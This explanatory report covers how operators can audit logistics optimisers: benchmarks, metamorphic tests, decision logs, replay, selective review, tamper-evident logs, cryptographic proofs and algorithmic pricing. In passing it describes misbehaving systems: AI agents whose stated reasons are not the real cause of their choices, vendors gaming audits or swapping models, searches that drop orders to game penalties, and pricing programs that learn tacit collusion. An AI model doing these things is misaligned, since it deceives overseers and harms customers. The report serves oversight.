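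Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) report in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* that 61 of the 100 instances in CVRPLib's main set have proven optimal solutions. Nobody has improved the best-known solutions to the other 39 since June 2021, so these are probably optimal or very close. On this set, a solution's distance from the best-known one is therefore nearly the same as its optimality gap.

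The records are less settled for a new set with 1,000 to 10,000 customers per instance. In a 30-day contest that began in January 2026, teams improved the set's records 1,932 times. The largest total improvement on any instance was 0.42%, so the original records were already good, but they were not lower bounds.

Queiroga and colleagues also compared eight routing programs on the main set, allowing ten minutes per run. AILS-II averaged 0.08% above the best-known solutions, HGS-CVRP 0.15%, and OR-Tools, Google's free toolkit, 3.95%. HGS-CVRP was best on the smaller instances and AILS-II on the larger ones, so an operator should look at scores for problems of its own size.

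Public instances can also expose a weak learned policy. *LINC* (2026) compares its learned routing method with earlier ones on the Solomon instances, a well-known set of routing problems. On one instance with a reference distance of 827, an earlier method called POMO planned routes totalling 1,063, which is 29% longer. LINC's routes were within 1% of the reference.

LINERLIB is the usual test set for container lines, which sail fixed schedules. Brouer, Alvarez and colleagues introduced it in 2013 in *A Base Integer Programming Model and Benchmark Suite for Liner-Shipping Network Design*, using data from Maersk and public sources. They gave the first best-known solutions for six of its seven instances. The project's GitHub page, *A benchmark suite for liner shipping network design problems*, hosts the data, but later records are more scattered, with Google, for example, publishing its results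 on its own site.

MIRPLib, kept at Georgia Tech, is a library of maritime inventory routing problems, in which a planner schedules ships and must also keep ports from running out of stock or storage space. *MIRPLib*, the paper that introduced the library, says no such data had been public before. The site lists the best-known cost and lower bound for each problem instance. For one instance with six ships and a planning horizon of 120 periods, the cost equals the bound, so the solution is optimal. For another with 17 ships and the same horizon, the best-known plan costs 105,766 and the bound is 84,970. The site gives this gap as 19.7% because it divides by the plan's cost, whereas dividing by the bound gives 24.5%. An auditor who compares gaps from two vendors should check that both used the same denominator.

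The site's latest listed update is from November 2018, so later research may have narrowed these gaps. *A Heuristic Algorithm Based on Beam Search and Iterated Local Search* (2025) still uses the instances and cites the site for the best-known solutions.

The closest match to the invented exporter may be a benchmark set for ships that carry separate cargoes between ports. *Industrial and Tramp Ship Routing Problems* (2018) describes 240 instances based on real-life scenarios, 60 of which cover long-distance voyages with full loads. At the time, 123 had no proven optimal solution.

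### What a good score misses

None of these instances contains the operator's own data. The vehicle routing sets that Queiroga and colleagues describe place customers at random or in clusters on a flat square, where trucks drive in straight lines. LINERLIB uses real ports, but its compilers last consulted their sources in January 2011, and its distances have a 5% margin of error. A vendor that beats a rival by 2% on these instances may not do so on the exporter's routes.

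Test sets can also contain mistakes that go uncorrected for years. In LINERLIB's World Small instance, an error turned demands of more than 1,000 containers into numbers between 1 and 2. The maintainers added a corrected file in February 2024, more than ten years after the first release, and kept the old one for comparison with earlier work. A vendor's score on World Small therefore means little unless the vendor says which file it used.

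The instances and their best solutions are public, so a vendor may also have tuned its software to score well on them, or even stored the answers. Google reports results for only the five largest LINERLIB instances, because developers usually use the other two for tuning. Solution quality also depends on computing time. The winners of the vehicle routing contest used about 117 years of processor time, and an operator that needs a plan in ten minutes won't get the same quality.

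The score also depends on the stated objective. Google compared its shipping networks with the reference networks published with LINERLIB. When cargo had to arrive within set transit times, Google's networks earned 92–145% more profit on the four instances with a reference network. Without that requirement, they earned only 2–5% more. The search that produced the reference networks ignored transit times, so most of the larger gain comes from judging those networks on an objective they weren't designed for. Google also reported a 1–11% advantage over results from a 2020 study by Koza and colleagues, but isn't fully confident that both used the same assumptions.

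The profit figures also need care because they include more than cash. Google's formula credits a network with an extra $1,000 for each container it ships, to represent the cost of turning a customer away. In the Mediterranean instance, Google's network earns a profit of $5.23 million and the reference network $2.63 million. Without the credit, Google's network would lose about $0.16 million and the reference network about $1.47 million. The credit may be a sensible way to value customers, but the 99% improvement in profit includes it and so doesn't measure the change in cash.

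### Building a private benchmark

An operator can avoid most of these problems with a test set of its own. The invented exporter's auditor could build one as follows:

1. Freeze past cases. Each case is one week's planning, with about five cargoes, the ships on offer, the contract dates, and the forecasts as they stood that week. The auditor draws 40 weeks at random from several years, so that the set includes storms and harvest peaks.
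2. Hide them. The exporter should set these weeks aside before it gives the vendor its records, since the vendor could otherwise train the optimiser on them. If the vendor already has everything, the auditor can change cargo sizes, dates and ship names until a stored answer no longer fits.
3. Write an independent checker. Somebody outside the vendor writes the constraints and the cost formula from the exporter's own documents, including $27,000 for each day of delay rather than the vendor's $20,000.
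4. Solve each case again with a second solver, once within the vendor's time limit and once overnight. The overnight run gives a better plan, a lower bound, or both.
5. Submit the cases through the vendor's normal channel and score the plans. The vendor should learn only the overall score, and the auditor should replace cases regularly, because each use reveals something about them.

If the optimiser returns a plan that breaks a constraint, the auditor should count it as a failure rather than average its cost with the others. Suppose all 40 plans pass and the average week looks like this:

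| Plan for the same week (invented figures) | Cost |
|---|---|
| Exporter's planners | $4.30 million |
| Vendor's optimiser | $4.20 million |
| Second solver, overnight | $4.10 million |
| Lower bound | $4.00 million |

The optimiser's plan costs 2.3% less than the planners' and has an optimality gap of 5%. The second solver found a plan that is $100,000 cheaper, so the optimiser's plan costs at least that much more than necessary. The bound limits the excess to $200,000. Over the 48 such weeks needed for 240 voyages, an excess of $100,000 a week would total $4.8 million, nearly as much as the exporter's $5.04 million gain measured against its adjusted baseline.

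The exporter could use this result to negotiate, or to ask whether a longer search would save more than it costs. But all four figures depend on the auditor's cost formula. If the formula leaves out a cost, both solvers will ignore it, and their agreement won't reveal the omission. The benchmark therefore can't replace a field experiment.

Forty weeks may contain few extreme cases. The auditor can add artificial ones, for example by closing a port or doubling the queue outside it, and use the second solver to confirm that a permitted plan exists.

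### FM Logistic and the missing test tours

A Google Cloud project shows why test cases should be separate from the cases used to develop the software. In *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*, Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) describe a warehouse in Poland with more than 17,700 picking locations, where operators on electric trucks collect cartons. To shorten their routes, FM Logistic, which runs the warehouse, used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write many variants of a program, scores them and builds on the best.

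AlphaEvolve started with FM Logistic's existing routing program. It scored each variant by the average distance travelled per pick on 60 tours, taken from "over one hour" of work. Variants lost points if they overloaded a forklift, missed an order, assigned a box twice, let newer orders overtake older ones, or took too long to run. The best variant was 10.4% better than the old program and is now in production. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria say the improvement will save more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year at full scale.

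Their account mentions only the tours that AlphaEvolve used for scoring. If there were no others, the 10.4% probably overstates the improvement, because the search picked the winner for its score on those 60 tours, and a top score is usually partly luck.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that part could be. Suppose the difference between two programs typically varies by 10 percentage points from tour to tour. The average difference over 60 tours then has a standard error of 10/√60, or about 1.3 points. If AlphaEvolve tried 1,000 independent programs that were all as good as the old one, the best would still appear about 4 points better. Real variants resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but the system tested thousands of them, which increases it. Luck could therefore explain a meaningful share of the 10.4%, but not all of it.

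Sixty new tours would remove this bias and, under the same assumptions, give an estimate of the improvement to within about 2.5 points either way. They should come from different days and seasons, because tours from a single hour share the same orders, staff and congestion, and a program that does well on a quiet morning may do badly in the week before Christmas.

New tours would also show whether the program breaks any rules. If the penalty for missing an order is small enough, a search can miss the order to shorten the route, and the account doesn't give the penalty sizes. FM Logistic has one advantage over the invented exporter because staff can read and change the rules that make up its new program. They can look for bad rules, but they can't learn from reading them how many kilometres the program saves.

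### Changing the question in a way whose effect is known

Some optimisers are hard to check against any bound because nobody can write down the full problem. Metamorphic testing is a partial substitute. The auditor changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the output shows that effect.

The transport problem has a simple test of this kind, which is to add 1 to the unit cost of both routes from A. Every permitted plan ships 60 units from A, so each plan's total cost rises by exactly 60 and the best plan stays the same. If the optimiser now sends grain a different way, it has responded to a change that shouldn't affect its decision.

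In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) applied the method to electricity grids. The models they tested estimate how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the grid's limits. Peng and Nair defined 13 changes that leave the real problem the same, such as listing the grid's components in a different order or adding a second grid that isn't connected to the first.

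Peng and Nair tested 17 configurations. Two were trained models, and the other 15 had random weights, to show whether the design alone guarantees consistent answers. All 17 failed at least six of the 13 tests. The threshold was strict, but each still failed at least four tests when it was a thousand times looser.

For one trained model, GridSFM-Open, changing the order of the rows shifted the cost of the proposed generation by a median of 23.4% of the correct cost. Peng and Nair traced the model's inconsistencies mainly to the code that prepares its inputs, which partly relied on a component's position in the list. An ordinary accuracy test might never find this fault, since it would present each grid in only one order. The proposed plans violated the grid's physical limits, so no operator could have used them as they stood, and the 23.4% isn't a financial loss.

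Peng and Nair did not test logistics software, but the method transfers easily. Suppose an auditor takes one frozen week from the invented exporter's private benchmark and reverses the list of available ships, and the cost of the optimiser's plan rises from $4.20 million to $4.31 million. The order of the list does not affect which plans are possible, so the auditor has proved, without a second solver or a lower bound, that the second plan costs at least $110,000 more than necessary.

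Other changes test other parts of the optimiser:

| Change to the week's input | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Double every price, including the weight on delay | Same plan, twice the cost |
| Add $10,000 to the cost of each of the five voyages | Same plan, $50,000 dearer |
| Offer a ship too small for any of the cargoes | Same plan and cost |
| Allow one cargo to arrive three days later | The best cost stays the same or falls |

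The auditor should first submit the unchanged week several times, because some optimisers search at random and give slightly different answers each time. Different plans can also cost the same, so comparing costs is safer than comparing routes. The change must also leave the problem equivalent. Peng and Nair checked their changes on a conventional solver and withheld one combination of grid and change because the two costs differed slightly too much.

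An optimiser can pass these tests and still make poor decisions. A policy that always hires the first suitable ship in alphabetical order would pick the same ship however the list was arranged, and would still waste money. Peng and Nair also found that training models on altered inputs made them more consistent overall but worse on some individual tests, so the auditor should repeat the whole set after each retraining.

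Peng and Nair suggest that developers who keep their models private could run public tests themselves and publish signed results. If its contract allows, the invented exporter can do better by sending unmarked test queries, because the vendor won't know that two of the weeks are a test pair.

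## Keeping decision logs that an auditor can use

The invented exporter's auditor can test the optimiser on as many artificial weeks as the contract allows, but those tests won't show why one real cargo went to an expensive port last March. For that, the auditor needs a decision log that records the data the optimiser had, the options available to it, the option it chose and the consequences of that choice. The exporter and the vendor have to record these when the decision is made, because port queues change, terminals edit their web pages and vendors replace their software.

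### One rerouted cargo, field by field

Suppose the invented exporter's maize is 14 days out of Santos when the queue outside Alexandria grows. The sales contract also allows delivery at Damietta, another Egyptian port. Going on to Alexandria would cost a further $410,000 with four expected days of delay, and going to Damietta would cost $455,000 with one day. At $20,000 a day, the two plans score $490,000 and $475,000, so the optimiser prefers Damietta. A useful log entry would look like this:

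| Field | Entry (invented) | If the vendor hides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Voyage 117, revision 56, day 14, 06:00 | The exporter has it |
| Inputs as seen | Fuel at $540 a tonne, 11 ships waiting off Alexandria, the midnight weather forecast | The exporter has what it supplied, but not the vendor's own forecasts |
| Versions | Optimiser 4.2, queue forecast 2.8, data snapshot, random seed | The vendor can give version numbers without the files |
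| Objective weights | $20,000 per expected day of delay | The auditor can estimate them with test queries |
| Binding constraints | Last contract date (day 29) | The auditor can relax a limit in a test query and see whether the plan changes |
| Alternatives | Alexandria, $490,000; Damietta, $475,000 | The vendor can list them without showing its code |
| Choice and propensity | Damietta, 0.8 | Only the vendor knows the propensity, unless the exporter makes the draw |
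| Override | None; planner approved at 06:40 | The exporter has it |
| Outcome | Cost $462,000, delay 1.5 days | The exporter has it |

Each entry must record the inputs the optimiser had at the time, including any errors. If the port later corrects the queue from 11 ships to 7, the entry should still show 11. The outcome arrives weeks afterwards, so the exporter should add it as a separate, dated note and leave the original entry unchanged.

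A constraint is binding if it rules out a plan that would otherwise have been chosen. Here, a slower passage to Alexandria scored $470,000 but would have arrived on day 30, one day after the last contract date. If the buyer would have accepted a day's delay for a small discount, the exporter can learn from this field that it should have asked for the extra day.

The propensity is the probability that the optimiser would pick the option it took. Most solvers always return the plan with the best score, so their propensity is 1. In this example, the exporter has asked for some randomness, so when the two best plans score within $20,000 of each other, a random draw picks the better one 80% of the time.

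If the vendor hides the model, the exporter still has the data it supplied, the plan it received, its planner's response and the bills. These are enough to calculate the net gain and to check that the plan respected the contract. They don't explain the choice, but test queries can recover part of the explanation. Suppose the auditor resubmits the case and gradually raises the price of unloading at Damietta. The plan switches to Alexandria once Damietta costs $15,000 more than before. At that point Damietta costs $60,000 more than Alexandria and saves three days, so the hidden weight on delay is $20,000 a day. (The calculation works only if the vendor also supplies the expected delays.)

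### Replaying a decision

In a replay, the auditor runs the optimiser again on the logged inputs, using the logged versions and the random seed, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If the plan comes out the same, the entry probably contains everything that mattered. If it comes out different, the auditor looks for the cause:

1. Run the same input several times. If the answers vary, the seed is missing, or the solver stops after a fixed time and gets further on a faster computer.
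2. Check that the vendor restored the old version of every component, including the forecasts.
3. Compare each input with the exporter's own copy.
4. If an agent took part, feed it the saved replies from terminals and websites in place of live ones. A language model may still answer differently each time, so the auditor should repeat the run and compare how often it makes each choice.

Suppose the replay of the invented voyage returns Alexandria instead of Damietta, and at step 3 the auditor finds that the vendor's database now holds the corrected queue of seven ships. With seven ships, the expected delay at Alexandria is 2.5 days and the score is $460,000, which beats Damietta's. The optimiser's decision was reasonable given the information it had. The port's original count was at fault, and the vendor also needs to stop overwriting old data.

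Once a replay reproduces the original plan, the auditor can change one input at a time to find out what the decision depended on. For example, the optimiser would have stayed with Alexandria if the weight on delay had been below $15,000.

Replay can also reveal inputs missing from the log. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for systems that query a cheap language model first and pay for a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. Two runs of such a system can produce the same answer with the same number of calls and the same cost, even if one used the correct answer to decide whether to pay for another call. An auditor who sees only the totals can't tell these runs apart.

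The test repeats a decision after changing one item that should still be hidden from the program, while holding constant everything the program was allowed to read, including its random draws. If the decision changes, the program used the hidden item, whether or not the log records it. Hu and colleagues planted faults in their own system, and their audit caught 99.8% of the unlogged reads without raising a false alarm on clean runs. In 34% of the comparisons that the faults corrupted, recalculating the results from valid records changed the conclusion about quality and cost. The test can only find dependence on items that somebody thinks to change, and it assumes that the software logs decisions accurately.

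An auditor could test a vendor's simulated savings the same way. The auditor keeps the forecast available on the day of departure and changes the weather that came afterwards. If the planned route changes, the software had access to weather data that would not have been available at departure.

### Choosing which decisions people review

Reviewing all 24,000 of the hypothetical exporter's yearly revisions would take 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the optimiser is wrong, but it is an inefficient way to catch mistakes, because staff would have to review 90% of the revisions to catch 90% of the mistakes.

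A more efficient method is to concentrate on doubtful decisions and spot-check the rest. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give a rule for doing this that keeps the share of missed errors near a chosen target. Each decision needs a confidence score between 0 and 1, which can come from a separate program. Reviewers read every decision that scores below a threshold, and a random few of those above it. After each error they find, the threshold moves by

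change = step × (1 − p − target) / p

where p is the probability that reviewers would see that decision. It is 1 below the threshold and equals the spot-check rate above it.

Suppose the exporter wants to miss at most 10% of errors, spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions and uses a step of 0.05. An error among the doubtful decisions lowers the threshold by 0.005, so reviewers check slightly less. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.85, so they check nearly everything for a while. The second change is much larger because reviewers see only one in 20 confident decisions, so each error they find there stands for about 19 others they missed.

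The same reasoning gives a running estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose that in one month reviewers read all 300 doubtful revisions and find 30 errors, then spot-check 85 of the other 1,700 and find one. Since they checked one in 20 of those, that error counts as 20, for an estimated total of 50 errors, 19 of them uncaught. The estimate is rough because a single spot-checked error accounts for 40% of it.

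Gibbs and colleagues prove that the rule works even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more reviewing. The expected share of missed errors differs from the target by at most

(1/step + 1/spot-check rate) / expected number of errors

With the exporter's settings, the formula's numerator is 40. If 2% of the 24,000 revisions are wrong, there are 480 errors, and the share of errors missed could be as high as 18% instead of 10%. If the exporter applied the rule only to its 240 original voyage plans and 12 of them were wrong, the formula would give no guarantee about the share missed.

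When errors are rare, the rule can instead limit the share of all decisions that are both wrong and unreviewed. With a target of 1%, the guaranteed limit over a year's revisions is about 1.2%. This guarantee is much weaker, because if only 1% of the revisions are wrong, staff could meet the target without reviewing any.

In experiments on screening harmful requests, annotating interviews and labelling data, the methods mostly kept missed errors close to the target. Missed errors slightly exceeded the target on some data, including requests that people had disguised to fool automated judges. None of the experiments involved freight. The proofs also assume that the reviewer is always right, which is unlikely when a planner has ten minutes to judge a route. The exporter can help by defining an error in advance, for example as a plan that, on the information available to the optimiser at the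 time, breaks a constraint or costs at least $10,000 more than a logged alternative. If reviewers judged plans by their outcomes, they would count bad luck as error.

### Valuing a policy that nobody ran

Logged propensities let the auditor estimate what a different policy would have cost without trying it. This is called off-policy estimation, and it weights each result by how much more or less often the new policy would have made that choice:

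estimated cost = average of result × (new policy's probability / logged propensity)

Suppose the optimiser made ten similar choices between two ports, with propensities of 0.8 for port A and 0.2 for port B. It sent eight cargoes to A at $100,000 each and two to B at $90,000 each, for an average of $98,000. The auditor wants to know what sending all ten to B would have cost.

| Port | Cargoes | Cost each | New probability / propensity | Weighted cost, total |
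|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 90 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 2 × 90 × 5 = 900 |

The total divided by ten decisions is 90, so sending every cargo to B would have saved an estimated 8 per cargo. A policy that chose each port half the time would have cost 95 per cargo by the same method.

Now suppose the optimiser makes no random choices and always picks the port it expects to be cheaper. If it expects A to be cheaper each time, all ten cargoes go to A at 100. The log contains no result for B, the propensity of B is zero, and the auditor can't apply the formula. The optimiser could be wrong about B for years and its log would contain no evidence of the mistake. A fixed rule that sometimes picks B doesn't solve the problem. If the rule picks B when A has a long queue, for example, the log will contain costs for B only on those days, and B might cost more or less on other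 days.

Random choice costs money, though the exporter can limit how much. If half of its 240 voyages a year have two plans within $20,000 of each other, and the draw selects the second-best plan for a fifth of those, 24 voyages a year will follow a plan that the optimiser scored lower. At an average difference of $10,000, this costs $240,000 a year, or about 5% of the exporter's estimated gain of $5.04 million. The real cost may be lower, because the optimiser's scores can be wrong.

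The exporter can also make the draw itself by asking the vendor for the two best plans, picking one at random and logging the probability of that pick. This works even if the solver isn't random and the vendor shares nothing about its model. If the vendor makes the draw, the auditor should check the logged probabilities against the choices made. For example, options logged with a probability of 0.2 should have been picked about one time in five.

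Estimates from a small log are unreliable. If three of the ten cargoes had gone to B by chance instead of two, the formula would have given 135 instead of 90. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions gives 90 in both cases. The auditor still needs enough cargoes at B to estimate the average cost there. If costs at B typically vary by 15 from one cargo to the next, estimating the average to within 5 takes about 35 cargoes sent there, or roughly 170 decisions.

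The method suits single choices better than long sequences, because the auditor has to multiply together the weights for every choice in a sequence. If a voyage had 100 revisions, each with a propensity of 0.9, and the new policy would certainly have made the same choices, that voyage would get a weight of about 38,000 and dominate the estimate. Interference can also distort the estimate, since a port that is cheap because few ships use it would become more expensive if every cargo went there. Off-policy estimates are therefore useful for choosing which policies to test in an experiment, but they can't replace the experiment.

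### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

An AI agent can add an explanation to every log entry, such as "I chose Damietta because of the queue at Alexandria." The language model could write the same sentence if something else had determined the choice, such as the order of the ports in a list. Because the explanation reads like a planner's note, an auditor may mistake it for the cause of the decision.

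Hu and colleagues studied logs of actions rather than written explanations. They found that a log could look complete, with the right answer and the right costs, and still omit the information that decided the outcome. They had to change the hidden information and watch the decision to find this out. A written explanation deserves less trust than these logs because it comes from the model whose choice is in question, whereas a separate recorder wrote down each call in their system.

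An auditor can test a stated reason the same way. Suppose the invented exporter's agent picks Damietta in 19 of 20 replays. The auditor removes the queue at Alexandria from the input and runs it 20 more times. If the agent now picks Damietta only twice, the queue mattered. If it still picks Damietta 18 times, the queue made little difference, even if the agent gave it as the reason. The auditor can then look for the real cause by reversing the list of ports or changing the wording of a terminal's email.

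The log should still include the agent's explanations, labelled as its own statements. They can reveal a false belief, such as that a closure is still in force when it ended last week, and they suggest which inputs to test first. An operator shouldn't use them to settle a dispute with a customer, or accept them as proof that the agent ignored something it wasn't supposed to use.

### Showing that the log is complete

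All of these uses fail if the vendor can quietly drop or edit bad entries. The simplest protection is for the exporter to store its own copy of each entry as it arrives. A year's 24,000 entries, at one megabyte each, would take up 24 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. But if the two copies later differ, the exporter can't prove that the vendor changed its version.

A hash chain solves this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before:

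hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

When each log entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it, changing entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. If both parties sign the latest hash each evening, neither can rewrite earlier days without the other noticing. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. The vendor can still alter an entry before that evening's signing, record a false one from the start or leave one out. A party that keeps the only copy of the hashes can also rebuild the entire chain.

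To find missing or false entries, the auditor needs records that the vendor doesn't control. The invented exporter paid for 240 voyages, so the log should cover 240. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, so the auditor can compare their tracks with the logged routes and speeds. If a ship sped up on day nine and the log shows no order to do so, somebody has to explain the change. Suppose the log covers only 236 voyages, and each of the missing four cost $300,000 more than its baseline. Leaving them out would hide $1.2 million. Averaged over the year's 240 voyages, that is $5,000 a voyage, almost a quarter of the estimated gain of $21,000.

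A computer can do most of the matching, but staff have to investigate the mismatches, many of which will have innocent causes such as a late invoice or a gap in radio coverage. Crews can also switch off the transmitter or send false positions. Reconciliation only covers decisions that somebody carried out. A plan that the optimiser proposed and then withdrew leaves no invoice or track, so the exporter's own copies are the only check on it.

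### Proving which model made the plan

A complete log doesn't prove that the optimiser under test is the one in service. Volkswagen's cars, for instance, contained software that behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. Replaying real decisions from the exporter's own copies is the best check, but if the vendor refuses because the model is secret, cryptographic methods are an alternative.

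A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system for producing such proofs in audits of AI models. The vendor first publishes a hash of its model, which commits it to that version. It can then prove that this version produced a given output from a given input, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

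The proofs take far longer than the calculation. For a very small model with 110 parameters, an ordinary prediction took about 5 microseconds and a proof about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking a proof took about 0.14 seconds. For image models with up to 3.5 million parameters, each proof took about 8 seconds on a desktop computer. At that rate, proofs for all 24,000 of the invented exporter's revisions would take about 53 hours of computing a year, which is manageable. But some learned policies in logistics have billions of parameters, and Scaramuzza and colleagues tested nothing near that size. They also tested only predictions by learned models, so their results don't show how long it would take to prove the steps of a solver that searches for ship schedules.

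The vendor can reduce the computing time by proving only a random sample of decisions and adding the rest to a hash chain. With proofs for one prediction in 100, the average time for the smallest model fell to about 6 milliseconds. The vendor can instead run the model in a sealed part of a processor that reports which software it is running. Earlier studies found that calculations took at most about twice as long this way, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a flaw in the seal.

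A proof applies to the model the vendor committed to, but the vendor might run a different one in service. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". The exporter can narrow the gap by keeping its own copies of the plans it receives, then choosing some at random for the vendor to prove. The vendor has to prove that the committed model produces exactly those plans. If it used a different model, it would fail whenever the two models disagreed on a sampled plan.

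Two smaller problems remain. First, the proof system rounds the model's numbers, which can cause a relative error of up to 0.1%. On a $900,000 plan this is $900, enough to change the choice between two nearly equal plans. Second, a valid proof shows only that the model did the calculation, so a bad model with false inputs can pass.

### Asking questions the provider can't recognise

Companies may also treat an auditor's questions differently from a customer's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta, which keeps a public library of its advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams in the library, although Meta had not fixed the wider problem.

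A provider that knows the questions needs to change very few answers. In an audit of whether a model treats two groups equally, with 200 questions about each, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The researchers propose a procedure that makes this harder:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a hash.
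3. The auditor looks up a random subset using private information retrieval, a form of encrypted search that hides which answers it reads.
4. The auditor compares a few answers with ones it already has from elsewhere.

Because the provider doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more of them. On one dataset about criminal defendants, Godinot and colleagues calculated that a provider would have to change 156 answers instead of 39 to hide half the gap between racial groups. With 20 known answers to check against, the chance of catching it rose from 37% to 60%. On a dataset where one group was very small, the chance was under 3% even with 50 known answers.

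The encrypted search is fast. One lookup took about a millisecond in a small database and under four seconds in an eight-gigabyte one. The larger burden is that the provider must answer every question in the set. If the invented exporter's auditor wanted to read 200 plans from a set of 2,000 artificial voyages, the vendor would have to plan all 2,000.

For freight, the method has a serious weakness. The vendor can see the whole set, so it could plan all 2,000 voyages with a better optimiser than the one in service. Only the known answers would reveal this. The exporter can provide some by including past voyages with changed names and dates, for which it already holds the live plans. If the vendor has altered a share m of the answers and each of k known answers has a probability q of looking like the others, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

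1 − (1 − q × m)^k

With 20 past voyages and q at 0.8, the auditor would have an 81% chance of catching a vendor that altered 10% of the plans, but only a 28% chance of catching one that altered 2%.

An exporter that can already send unmarked test voyages doesn't need encrypted search. Encrypted search is more useful to a regulator or an outside auditor, because the vendor will recognise their requests however they arrive.

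### Which laws require a log

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not started yet. According to the law firm Steptoe, recent amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

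An ordinary freight optimiser will probably never have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system becomes high-risk, the first of which is to appear in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the annex's eight areas, which include employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not freight. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the infrastructure entry applies to safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It therefore doesn't cover shipping or ports.

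A system is also high-risk under product safety law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains in its introduction that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation" and similar purposes don't qualify. Software that only chooses cheaper ships, routes or stock levels fits that description.

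The exception most likely to affect a logistics company is employment. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. If the invented exporter's vendor added a feature that ranked drivers by past speed and gave the fastest the best routes, that feature could be high-risk even though the route planner isn't. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission looks only at a system's intended purpose, so having a manager approve each assignment wouldn't change this.

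Financial rules apply to some of the trading that surrounds a cargo. The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to keep records that let the regulator check their compliance. Firms that trade at high frequency must also store every order in sequence, including cancelled ones. The directive covers commodity derivatives and certain derivatives on freight rates. Its rules on algorithmic trading also bind some commodity traders that trade directly on an exchange without needing a licence. A contract to hire a ship isn't a financial instrument, but if the invented exporter's optimiser also bought freight futures to protect against rising hire costs, the exporter would need legal advice about those trades.

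The EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, REMIT, has required similar records for algorithmic trading since its reform in 2024. It covers contracts for electricity and natural gas, including their transport within the EU. A company whose software trades gas for delivery in Europe may have to keep records under it, but one that ships maize to Egypt doesn't. The exporter has to secure the logs of its ordinary voyages by contract. Keeping them for six months would be too short, since its auditor needs a full year of voyages.

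## Auditing the prices an optimiser sets

Some optimisers also set the prices customers pay. If an operator's profit rises after it starts using one for pricing, the business may have become more efficient or may be charging more, and the profit figure alone won't show which.

Suppose the invented exporter sells spare space on its trucks to farmers who need grain carried to Santos. Each tonne costs it $6 to carry. Its staff used to charge $9 a tonne and sold 25 tonnes a day, for a daily profit of $75. An optimiser then takes over the pricing, and profit rises to $90. It could have done this by charging $7.80 and selling 50 tonnes, filling space on trucks that used to leave half empty, or by charging $12 and selling 15 tonnes. Farmers gain in the first case and lose in the second, but a switchback experiment would show the same 20% rise in profit for both.

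Price and volume are enough to tell these two cases apart, but many real cases are less clear. A good pricing system charges more at harvest, when trucks are scarce, and less in quiet months. An auditor therefore needs to know whether prices are above the competitive level. Economists usually define that level as the prices at which no seller could earn more by changing its price while its rivals kept theirs.

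### How programs can raise prices without communicating

The first well-known evidence of algorithmic collusion came from simulations of Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn. The program usually posts the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reviews this research. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, programs instructed only to maximise their own profit learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Critics later argued that the simulations didn't show that such programs systematically learn to collude, and that poor exploration of other prices could produce similar results.

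A later simulation by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, shows the size of the effect in a simple market. Two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 competed for a million rounds, with prices between 0 and 1. In most of the 100 repetitions, they settled on these prices:

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Price the programs reached | 0.60 | 0.65 |
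| Profit per round at competitive prices | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Profit per round at the prices reached | 0.169 | 0.122 |

If seller 1 had gone back to 0.50 while its rival stayed at 0.65, it would have earned about 0.176 a round. Its program's estimates were wrong, so it didn't go back. This simple kind of Q-learning can't represent a rival whose prices also change, and the program tried random prices in only 1% of rounds.

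Some evidence comes from real markets too. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that prices rose substantially after both firms in a two-firm market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing.

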